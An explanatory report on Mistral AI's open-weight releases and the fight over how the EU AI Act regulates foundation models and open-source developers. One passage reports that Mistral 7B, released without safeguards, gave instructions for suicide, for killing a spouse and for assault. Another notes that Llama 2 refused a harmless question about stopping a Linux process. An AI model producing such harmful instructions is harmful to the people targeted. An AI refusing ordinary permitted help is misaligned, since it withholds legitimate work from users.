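# Mistral AI, French sovereignty and the open-source fight over the EU AI Act

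## Mistral's torrent releases and the draft AI Act

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023: Arthur Mensch, from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, joined them as an adviser and shareholder. The company raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old and had no model. In September it released its first model online for anyone to download.

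That same year the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. One of the hardest questions was what the law should require of companies that build models like Mistral's, and whether it should require less of those that publish their models openly. Mistral lobbied against binding rules on models, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy adopted much of its argument. The campaign's supporters appealed to European sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to build, run and keep using AI without permission from foreign firms or governments. Groups that had been building open-source AI for years instead wanted a binding law with lighter duties for open developers.

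### Weights, licences and magnet links

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers choose an architecture, the arrangement of the calculations, and then train the model on text by adjusting the numbers inside it until its output fits the patterns in that text. Those numbers are called weights, or parameters. Anyone with the weights and a modest amount of code can run the model on their own machines. A company can keep the weights on its servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or it can publish them. A model has "open weights" if its developer has published them, regardless of the licence or whether the training data are publicly known.

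Mistral released the file under Apache 2.0, a long-established free and open-source licence. Like other such licences, it lets anyone use, study, change and share the work. It allows commercial use and requires little beyond keeping the legal notices.

Releasing a model's weights under an open licence still leaves much about the model undisclosed. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 position paper that the research group EleutherAI signed with GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations, contrasts models with ordinary software. Source code is usually enough for a programmer to explain and reproduce what a normal program does, but a model's behaviour also depends on the training data and training code, which nobody can read off the finished weights. Mistral's first announcement did not describe its data.

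The company also published in an unusual way, through BitTorrent. An ordinary download comes from a server, whose owner can delete the file. BitTorrent has no central server for the file and instead splits it into pieces that users send to one another. A "seeder" is a user who has the whole file and keeps it available. A magnet link is a line of text containing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The user's BitTorrent program uses the hash to find people who have the file, then checks each piece as it arrives.

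Nobody can replace the file with a corrected version under the same link, because a changed file has a different fingerprint. There is also no central copy to remove. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explains that a single remaining seeder is enough to keep the file in circulation. Mistral could publish a better model later, but it could not withdraw the old one. It had no legal way to do so either, because the Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms.

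The torrent probably matters less than the headline suggests, because Mistral also posted the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and any popular download leaves thousands of copies on private disks. BitTorrent did rule out a takedown in the first hours, before those copies existed.

### What Mistral released, and what it kept

Mistral used this method three times between September 2023 and April 2024. In the same period it launched its first closed models.

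| Model | Date | Parameters | How people could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7.3 billion | Torrent, Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | Torrent, Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Medium | December 2023 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mistral Large (first version) | February 2024 | Undisclosed | Closed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | Torrent, Apache 2.0 |

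The selling point of the first release was performance for its size. Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral 7B* (2023), reported that the model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight family, on every benchmark the company ran. The technical paper that followed in October, also titled *Mistral 7B* (2023), gave the model a score of 52.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 34.3% for the larger Llama. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the two were nearly level at 69.9% and 69.6%, and the researchers suggested that a small model has less room to store facts. Mistral ran all these evaluations itself, including Llama's. The scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but in 2023 they meant that a firm with one good graphics card could run a useful model without renting access to someone else's.

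The announcement's acknowledgements are also relevant to sovereignty. Mistral thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for round-the-clock help with its computing cluster, and the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Italy.

The two Mixtral models use a different design, called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network come in eight parallel versions, or experts, and a small router selects two of them for each piece of text. Mixtral 8x7B therefore uses only about 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at any moment (its active parameters), so it takes less computation to train and run than a conventional model of the same total size. Mistral claimed in 2023 that Mixtral 8x7B beat both the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on most benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B has the same design and is about three times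 the size.

Mistral published no weights for Mistral Medium or the first Mistral Large. This did not break any promise in its founding essay, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), where the company undertook to release "the strongest open models in parallel to developing our commercial offering" and announced proprietary models and hosted services. It promised to lead among open models, but not to open its own best model. Some readers understandably took Mistral for a pure open-source champion, since it also wrote of building "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly" and predicted that open models would soon outperform proprietary ones for most uses.

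### The unfiltered answers of Mistral 7B

Within days of the first release, the safety researcher Paul Röttger published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media also tested the model. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing, explained how to bring back American-style racial segregation, and gave instructions for suicide and for killing a spouse. It refused inconsistently, giving seven steps for attacking a woman in the street but declining to explain how to beat one's wife and recommending a therapist instead.

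Röttger objected mainly to Mistral's silence about safety when it released the model. The company had published no safety evaluation and had not mentioned safety publicly, so either it had run no tests or it had kept the results to itself. He told 404 Media that a well-funded organisation releasing a model for wide use owed the public some openness about safety, especially when it offered the model as an alternative to Llama 2, for which safety had been a key design principle. He said that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so at the start.

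Mistral did not immediately answer the reporter. 404 Media used an archived copy of the release page to establish that the company had added a short statement sometime after Röttger's posts. The statement described the chat version, Mistral 7B Instruct, as a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism, and invited the community to help find ways to make it respect guardrails. A similar note appeared on Hugging Face, also after the release.

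The October paper went further, though its researchers did not present it as a reply to anyone. They wrote a four-sentence system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's question, telling the model to avoid harmful and prejudiced content. With this prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe requests in their test set. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability scored out of ten, fell slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Meta's equivalent prompt lowered the same model's score to 6.38. The researchers also gave an example of over-caution. Asked how to kill a Linux process, that is, stop a program, Llama 2 with its safety prompt refused to help, while Mistral's model answered correctly.

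This is decent evidence that a business that wants a polite chatbot can have one with little effort. It does little to address Röttger's concern, because the prompt is optional and a person who wants the harmful answer can leave it out. Mistral's policy, since stated in its *Model weights* documentation, is to release open models "not tuned for safety" so that users can test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The founding essay had already argued that developers who hold the weights can set their own guardrails instead of accepting the choices of a supplier they cannot inspect, and that public bodies can audit an open model for flaws.

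In response to concerns about the unfiltered answers, advocates of open release say that language models mostly repeat what is already on the web. 404 Media granted the point but noted that a Google search on killing one's wife put a domestic violence hotline first. Neither side had measured whether the model gave a malicious user anything new, and for a model this small it quite possibly did not. The more lasting question was whether a company should have to test a model for such risks before a release it cannot undo. In September 2023 no EU law on AI required such testing, though a draft already under consideration would have.

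### Three drafts of one law

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. It regulated uses of AI according to their risk. A few practices would be banned, high-risk uses such as sorting job applications would have to meet a list of requirements, some other systems would only have to disclose that they were AI, and the rest would be largely unregulated. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, explains that this scheme fitted the new models badly because it borrowed from product law, where a product has one well-defined purpose. A model that can both draft poems and screen job applicants has no single intended use to classify. EleutherAI and its co-signatories read the 2021 draft as not covering model weights on a public website until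 somebody built them into a high-risk system.

The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, began to close that gap before ChatGPT existed. In May 2022 member states discussed a compromise text on "general-purpose" systems, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* records that the definition included systems released as open-source software. France, which would later lead the resistance to rules on models, wrote this early version of them while it held the Council's presidency. Cédric O was then in his last days as France's digital minister.

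Under the position the Council adopted in December 2022, some of the high-risk requirements could extend to general-purpose systems, but only in situations that a later implementing act would define. According to Allen & Overy's *The Council of the EU adopts an approach*, that act would have to weigh technical feasibility, market developments and the effect on people's rights. Open-source groups were immediately uneasy. In *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), Creative Commons asked for a tailored approach to the sharing of open-source tools, arguing that a general-purpose system can be used in countless ways.

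The European Parliament went a good deal further. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary, European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full text, in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A new Article 28b gave every provider of such a model duties to meet before release. The provider had to:

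- show how it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove;
- use only training data that it had checked for suitable sources and possible bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and keep them up throughout the model's life;
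- build in ways to measure energy use and, once technical standards existed, apply them to reduce it;
- write technical documentation and instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generating text, images, audio or video also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with AI, train the model with adequate safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

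These duties applied to openly released models too. Article 2(5e) of Parliament's text exempted AI components under free and open-source licences, but it excluded foundation models from the exemption. Article 28b also listed open-source licences among the forms of distribution it covered. There was no size threshold, and EleutherAI and its co-signatories counted several hundred open models that already met the definition of a foundation model. Parliament defended the duties on the grounds that they stopped short of treating foundation models as high-risk, and that companies building on a model needed protection because they had no control over how its developer had made it.

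Mistral 7B would almost certainly have fallen under Article 28b, and the September release would not have complied because it had no published risk assessment, training data summary or built-in safeguards. Mistral could have supplied those with some weeks of work. The duty to maintain safety throughout the model's life would have been harder to meet with a torrent, since a provider cannot fix copies it does not control. Parliament did not specify in its text how an open developer should do that.

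None of the three drafts was law. The June vote opened the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a single text that Parliament and Council must then each approve. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) forecast a final version before the end of the year, and the negotiators met that timetable despite objections from France, Germany and Italy in November. On 7 December, during the last round of talks, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose AI models, roughly what Parliament had called foundation models, and had largely excluded open-source ones from the obligations. They reached agreement on the whole Act late on 8 December. Mistral posted the magnet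 link for Mixtral 8x7B at almost the same time, on 8 or 9 December depending on the account. Both dates fall after the provisional agreement on models, so the release can hardly have shaped it.

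## Whether the law should regulate models or only their uses

The objections that France, Germany and Italy raised in November 2023 closely matched the public argument of Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive. Mensch held that the law should regulate what people do with a language model, not the model itself. Parliament's negotiators and many AI researchers thought that some dangers come from the model and that only its maker can deal with them.

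### Mistral's case

In a November 2023 statement, which the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog, Mensch compared a model to C, a programming language used to write operating systems and many viruses. He wrote that governments ban the malware and strengthen the networks but do not regulate the language. Mensch described foundation models as a more abstract way of programming a computer, and claimed that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

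He divided responsibility for safety along the same line. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he defended the unfiltered answers of Mistral 7B at a conference in October, saying, "It was not a mistake." He thought the best way to make AI safe was to train a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse. In his view, application developers should be responsible for the safety of their applications, and model makers should give them tools for adding guardrails.

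Mensch also told TIME in May 2024, "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models." He argued that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively, and that the safest technologies were open source. He said that for the foreseeable future he would not hold back a model because of what it could do, since the capabilities of Mistral's models were predictable.

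Others without a stake in Mistral reached similar conclusions. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, compared models to databases and transistors and thought that caps on their size would become outdated (quoted in Willison, 2023). Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI (2023), told the Bundestag in May 2023 that rules for generative AI should depend on the risk and the application.

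The economic argument had been made earlier, in the open letter *Artificial Intelligence*, which about 150 people, most of them company heads, published on 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote. Cédric O helped to start it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. All three of Mistral's founders signed, along with the heads of Siemens and Renault, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. They objected that Parliament's draft would regulate foundation models heavily whatever their use. This, they argued, would bring disproportionate costs and liability, and drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wrote that the draft would jeopardise "Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Georg Ringe, a law professor in Hamburg interviewed in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity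 gap’* (Shin, 2023), expected the burden to fall mainly on start-ups, because companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers".

The signatories, who included Mistral's founders, accepted in June that the authorities must enforce a duty of care in model development and safety testing before the introduction of new models. They objected to the law's method, and wanted it to state broad principles that an expert EU body would apply flexibly. Mistral released a model with no published safety test in September, but by November Mensch, its chief executive, opposed regulating models at all.

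### The November breakdown and the non-paper

Until early November, the negotiators seemed to be heading for a compromise. Spain, which negotiated for the member states because it held the Council presidency, had proposed two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* records that France, Germany and several others preferred to regulate AI systems according to their risk. VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* quotes an October interview in which Cédric O warned that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final shape.

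On 9 November, opponents of any rules on foundation models spoke up in the Council's telecommunications working group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting on Friday 10 November because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. France and Germany led the resistance and argued that domestic companies such as Mistral would suffer, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP that he would have given the law at most a 10% chance when he left the room, but put it at 50% by the following Wednesday.

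On 18 November the three governments circulated a non-paper, an informal position document. In Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, they adopted Mensch's premise that the risks lie in applications and not in the technology. They proposed to regulate general-purpose AI systems and to keep the models underneath out of the binding rules. ChatGPT would thus have fallen under the law while GPT-4, the model that powered it, would not, as Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, explained. For the models they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which would have worked as follows:

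- Every developer of a foundation model would publish a model card, a short document on how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments gave examples of the contents: the number of parameters, intended uses, results of bias studies, and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.
- Codes of conduct could follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed.
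- An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations.
- No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct reported breaches during an observation period, the EU could set up sanctions after an impact assessment.

The proposal made only the model card mandatory. Any eventual sanctions would have been for breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer who published an honest card for an unsafe model would have faced little risk of punishment. The proposal still required more than Mistral had done with its first model.

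The three governments did not mention open source. They also opposed the two-tier approach, which would have put heavier duties on the largest models, most of which were American at the time. Their position would therefore have relieved OpenAI and Google as much as Mistral, and probably more, because those two companies stood to face the heavier duties.

### The case for binding rules on models

Replies came within days. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, published in Le Monde, Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and eleven other specialists wrote that foundation models are notoriously unreliable, that even their designers do not precisely understand how they work, and that a growing number of products depend on them. They wanted independent experts to test the models before release and regularly afterwards.

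The first argument for regulating models was that application developers cannot fully correct faults that originate in the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, made this case in *Protect the EU AI Act*, its reply to the non-paper. It argued that a company building on a model will reproduce any bias in the training data, whatever the company does, and that developers can reduce factual errors but must start from whatever accuracy the model has. It also argued that nobody can fully test for predictability, interpretability or cybersecurity at the level of the finished application. Earlier in the year, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla, Hugging Face and elsewhere had concluded that application makers could not effectively mitigate risks inherited from a model, according to the Mozilla Foundation's summary of their brief,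 *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

A second argument for regulating models was that it costs less. In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), the law professor Philipp Hacker applied a standard idea from the economics of law, that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Correcting a model once is cheaper than correcting a thousand applications. Hacker cited an estimate that compliance would come to roughly 1% of development costs for models in the class of the original ChatGPT, and he thought Mistral could afford it. He had also signed the June letter, so its supporters were not fully united on regulating models.

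The choice matters to European industry because far more European companies use models than make them. Bengio and colleagues feared that, if the law covered only uses, manufacturers of aircraft, cars and energy equipment would be solely responsible for defects in models they had bought. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which according to the Future of Life Institute represented 45,000 enterprises, also wanted duties on model makers. Bengio and colleagues added that compliance would be a label of trust for new European developers, but offered no evidence that customers would pay for one.

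Critics also doubted that codes would bind anyone. In AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), addressed to Macron, Meloni and Scholz, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-signatories asked who would monitor the codes and warned that self-regulation gives companies that skimp on safety an advantage over those that comply. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It also noted that Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019 and that developers already used them widely, so requiring them would change little.

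In December 2023, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed a compromise, which its researchers did not present as their ideal law. Every commercial or well-funded developer would register its model and publish a report on its data sources, computing power, energy use, capabilities, risks and test results. Students, hobbyists and similar small developers would be exempt. Models with a large demonstrated impact on society would also require red-teaming, outside audits and reports of harmful incidents. The researchers suggested measuring impact by the number of users or of applications built on the model.

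The researchers then estimated the extra work each basic duty would require. They rated most items "minimal cost" because developers already had the information. Describing data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks would each involve "some cost". The estimate left out lawyers, which is a serious omission for a small company, and the researchers could not price the upper tier. Even so, they were right to ask opponents which specific items were so expensive, since the June signatories had complained of disproportionate costs without naming any.

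### How far the comparison with C holds

Like the programming language C, a general-purpose model has no single use, so its maker cannot list in advance every harm customers might do with it. The German digital association Bitkom made this point in support of the non-paper and added that a model's size does not measure its risk. Mistral, which had 22 employees, would have found it hard to set limits on Parliament's open-ended duty to reduce risks.

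The comparison is weaker when it comes to what the tool supplies, because a programmer who writes a virus in C has to know how to write one, whereas a sufficiently capable model can provide that knowledge or the finished code. The Future of Life Institute made a related point about instructions for weapons and pathogens. The comparison looked reasonable for a model as small as Mistral 7B, but it gets weaker as models become more capable. Faults are also harder to trace in a model. Its developers often cannot say why it gave a biased answer, while a programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code.

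Mistral's founding essay says that companies holding a model's weights can set their own guardrails. Its best reply to the case for binding rules starts there, because much of that case assumes that the downstream company has bought a product it cannot change. According to a machine-made summary on TubeGraph, Mensch also argued on a podcast by the investment firm Redpoint that if application makers must answer for safety, they will choose the models they can control best, and model makers will compete to offer that control. Direct rules on the technology, he argued, favour large companies that can influence regulators and standard-setting bodies.

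Relying on customers to press model suppliers for safety seems right for a bank that builds a chatbot and has engineers to test it. It works less well for harms to outsiders, since customers press suppliers hardest over harms they would have to pay for themselves. It does not work at all when someone downloads a model to commit fraud, because there is no application maker between that person and the model, and criminal law applies only after the fact.

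Mensch's claim that openness adds no risk has a similar weakness. Open-source software becomes safer partly because users install the fixes that others publish, and an outdated operating system mainly endangers the people still running it. But an old model without safeguards can endanger other people, and someone who wants harmful answers has no reason to update it. Hacker therefore proposed banning the full open release of models that perform above about the level of GPT-3.5, which would have covered Mixtral 8x7B. The Stanford researchers did not propose such a ban.

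The comparison with C is a decent argument against imposing all of Article 28b on every small model, but a poor one against mandatory testing of the most capable models. By opposing any tiers, the three governments rejected the obvious way to treat small and highly capable models differently.

### The December deal

Parliament was the first to compromise. Voss had rejected the non-paper, but on 27 November Parliament's negotiators offered to accept a code of conduct if the law also contained some basic binding duties, and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models that posed systemic risks. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that the Spanish presidency would not go beyond codes at that meeting. The Commission had meanwhile drafted a compromise that required documentation and official monitoring for the most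 powerful models. The draft replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", the term used in the final Act.

The deal of 8 December, reached after about 36 hours of talks, was much closer to Parliament's November offer than to the non-paper. The table compares the main points, except for the special treatment of open-source models.

| Issue | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
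|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding duties | Codes of conduct, with a mandatory model card | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to show compliance |
| Tiers | One | One | Two |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All foundation models | Left to codes | Only models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | All foundation models | Model card | All general-purpose models |
| Training data | Checks on sources and bias; copyright summary for generative models | No specific duty | Copyright policy and public summary |
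| Quality management system | All foundation models | None | None specifically required |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The three governments failed to prevent binding rules, tiers and penalties, but they won on the substance of the rules for ordinary models, where most of the obligations on Parliament's list were dropped. Corporate Europe Observatory called the result a major victory for large technology companies, and Hacker described the minimum standards as "extremely weak". Both were comparing the deal with Parliament's text. For developers of the largest models, the deal was considerably worse than what the non-paper had proposed.

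France was still unhappy. DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral* recounts that Macron, speaking in Toulouse a few days after the deal, singled out the rules on foundation models as a handicap for European companies. L'Express (2024) quoted him in French as saying that regulating much more than other countries was "not a good idea". France had some weeks to press for changes while officials turned the political agreement into legal text, but it did not block the law. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text on 2 February 2024.

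### Mistral's view of the Act after the deal

Mensch's tone changed quickly. By March 2024 he had told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable" for Mistral, as Corporate Europe Observatory noted. In May he told TIME that it was "very workable", because Mistral already documented and evaluated its models. He still worried about the summary of training data, since a small company's methods of selecting data were among its few trade secrets.

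The most generous reading, that Parliament's version would have threatened the company and the lobbying worked, may be partly true, especially of the open-ended duty to reduce risks. But the duties that Mensch now found easy were documentation and evaluation, which Parliament had also asked for and which the Stanford researchers had judged inexpensive. He had also argued in November against regulating models in principle, and the Act does regulate them.

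In March 2025 he still considered the law premature and too focused on technology, according to *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025). He no longer thought regulation was Europe's biggest problem, and said fragmented markets and European companies' lack of ambition in adopting AI were major challenges.

Mistral then signed the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the company among the signatories of the full code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, only for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but theducies behind the code are mandatory. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office could enforce them for new models a year later, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose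 AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Shortly before the code appeared, about 50 European business leaders asked the EU to postpone both these rules and those for high-risk systems, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. They called the rules unclear and overlapping. Mistral reportedly signed the request. A company can ask for a delay and also sign the code, since it can want the rules to apply later and still prepare for them now.

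In a later policy playbook, Mistral AI made a similar but more general request that new rules not apply until the relevant standards and guidelines are available. For general-purpose models, it asked the EU to clarify the documentation requirements and define the thresholds for systemic risk. These proposals aim to improve a law on models, although Mensch had argued in November 2023 that there should be no such law.

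## What open-source developers asked for and what the Act exempts

In July 2023, four months before Mensch argued against any law on models, six organisations with more experience of open-source AI asked for binding rules that volunteers and researchers could follow.

The six were EleutherAI, which had begun as a volunteer research group; GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code; Hugging Face; Creative Commons; LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets; and Open Future. GitHub and Hugging Face make money from hosting other people's work, so they also had a commercial interest. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) records that the group had already lobbied together in April, when it asked Parliament to delete the clause that denied general-purpose models the open-source exemption. The group did not object to rules for open systems in commercial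 or high-risk use. Parliament kept the clause, and in July the group turned to the trilogue.

### The five requests

The coalition asked the negotiators to:

1. define "AI component", a term that Parliament had used without explaining it;
2. make clear that developing open components together, and posting them in a public repository, does not bring a developer under the Act;
3. back an AI Office that would work with open-source developers;
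4. let the research exemption cover limited testing in real-world conditions, so that researchers could put up public demonstrations of their models;
5. set proportional requirements for foundation models.

GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might treat upstream projects as commercial products. The coalition pointed to two other EU laws then under negotiation, on cybersecurity and product liability. Both drafts exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial transaction and put the duties on the manufacturer that builds it into a product. But the coalition did not ask for a blanket exemption for models.

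Its objections to Parliament's Article 28b were more specific. A quality management system normally assumes a final product, which determines the standards to meet, and dedicated staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither. The reference to independent experts could mean that projects would have to hire outside specialists. Volunteers also tend to train on borrowed computers, and only their owner can measure the energy used accurately. The duty to keep documents for ten years assumed somebody would still be there to keep them, and EleutherAI was not a legal entity for almost its first three years.

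These are good reasons to exempt volunteers, but they hardly apply to Mistral, which had staff, investors and enough money for a legal department. The coalition accordingly proposed two sets of duties. Every foundation model on the market would have to meet the baseline set: risk assessment, checks on training data, technical documentation, and Parliament's transparency and copyright rules for generative models. The remaining duties, including the quality management system, would apply only to models in commercial deployment or above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. Mistral would probably have faced both sets whatever licence it used, because it was building a business on its models.

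The baseline still included the risk-assessment clause that mentioned independent experts, which the coalition had just described as a possible burden. The coalition presumably wanted a narrower reading of the clause.

### What the negotiators granted

The Act more or less met the first request. Under Recital 103, free and open-source AI components cover software and data, including models, tools, services and processes of an AI system. A recital explains how to read a law's articles but isn't binding by itself, so this is weaker than a definition in an article.

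The second request succeeded in part. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes Article 2(12), which exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to the transparency rules of Article 50. Those rules cover chatbots and software that generates text or images, which make up much of what people now build. The law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exception "surprisingly limited". Developers of free tools and components are also not required to help the companies that build on them, but the European Commission's *Recital 89* excludes general-purpose models from this exemption.

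Recital 109, in the full text published by the Council of the European Union, may be the most useful part of the Act for volunteers. Under it, people who develop models for non-professional or scientific research purposes need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models, though the Act encourages them to. Like the Act's other recitals, it is not legally binding on its own.

On the third request, the Act created an AI Office. Under Recital 111, the office is to consult scientists, industry and civil society about thresholds, but the recital does not single out open-source developers. The fourth request largely failed. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* confirms that models in research, development or prototyping fall outside the Act until their developers place them on the market. But Article 2(8) does not extend this exclusion to testing in real-world conditions,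 the restriction the coalition had wanted to loosen.

The fifth request influenced the law most. Open models in the Act's lower tier get a partial exemption. The table combines the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, as consolidated in July 2026, with those in two neighbouring articles.

| Duty | Ordinary model, no exemption | Ordinary model, open-source exemption | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
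|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU (developers outside the EU only) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment, safety and security | No | No | Yes |

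Most of the volunteers' practical problems no longer appear in the third column. The quality management system requirement has been dropped. Energy figures are now part of the technical documentation, which exempt developers do not have to write. The rules for general-purpose models still include ten-year record keeping, but the task falls to the authorised representative, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, and *Article 54* exempts developers of open models from appointing one. That exemption helps American and Chinese developers of open models but not Mistral, because it is based in Paris.

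The negotiators gave open-source developers more than the coalition had requested. The coalition would have accepted a requirement for technical documentation, which it called necessary for any successful open-source project because newcomers need it to contribute, but the Act waives that requirement for exempt models. The coalition would also have accepted risk assessment for every model, but the Act requires it only for the upper tier.

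### Why the data duties stayed

The two duties that remain concern training data. *Recital 104* explains that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the dataset or how the developer respected copyright.

The copyright policy must set out how a developer identifies and respects opt-outs. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved them, in which case developers need permission. The AI Office provides a template for the public summary. Under Recital 107, the summary should be broad in scope without much technical detail, for example by listing the main datasets and describing the other sources in words. It should also take account of trade secrets, which were Mensch's main remaining worry about the Act in 2024. The AI Office checks that the policy and summary exist but does not go through the training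 data work by work.

The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Companies that build on somebody else's model can also complain to the Commission about breaches, using the procedure in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But they cannot complain that the developer of an exempt model told them too little, because the developer was not required to give them any information.

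### Licences and money

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and how to use it. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on how it interprets these conditions. They are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act.

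Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains which licences qualify for the exemptions. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under the same terms. It may also let them put modified versions under a closed licence. A licence does not qualify if it restricts the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies above a certain number of users to get a further licence.

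Under Recital 103, a developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model or monetises it in another way, including through technical support, related services or a software platform. Using personal data counts as monetisation unless the only purpose is to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Transactions between microenterprises do not count, and posting a model in an open repository does not count by itself. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* also lists the absence of monetisation among the conditions in the guidelines.

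Mistral publishes weights for free and sells hosted access and services. Read strictly, Recital 103 could therefore deny Mistral the exemption even for a model under Apache 2.0. A narrower reading would count only payments that a user must make to obtain or use the released copy. This seems more sensible, because otherwise nearly every company that builds a business around an open model would lose the exemption, but the recital's wording does not settle which reading is correct.

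### Mistral's models under the two tests

Since April 2024 Mistral has used a wide range of licences. It released Codestral, a coding model, in May 2024 under a licence that forbade commercial use. It has released many of its smaller models under Apache 2.0 but kept several of its Medium models closed. The table shows whether each of its main open-weight models passes the licence test and how much training text would put it in the upper tier.

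| Model | Released | Licence | Licence test | Tokens needed for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Passes | 228 trillion |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Mistral Research License | Fails | 14 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Passes | 41 trillion |
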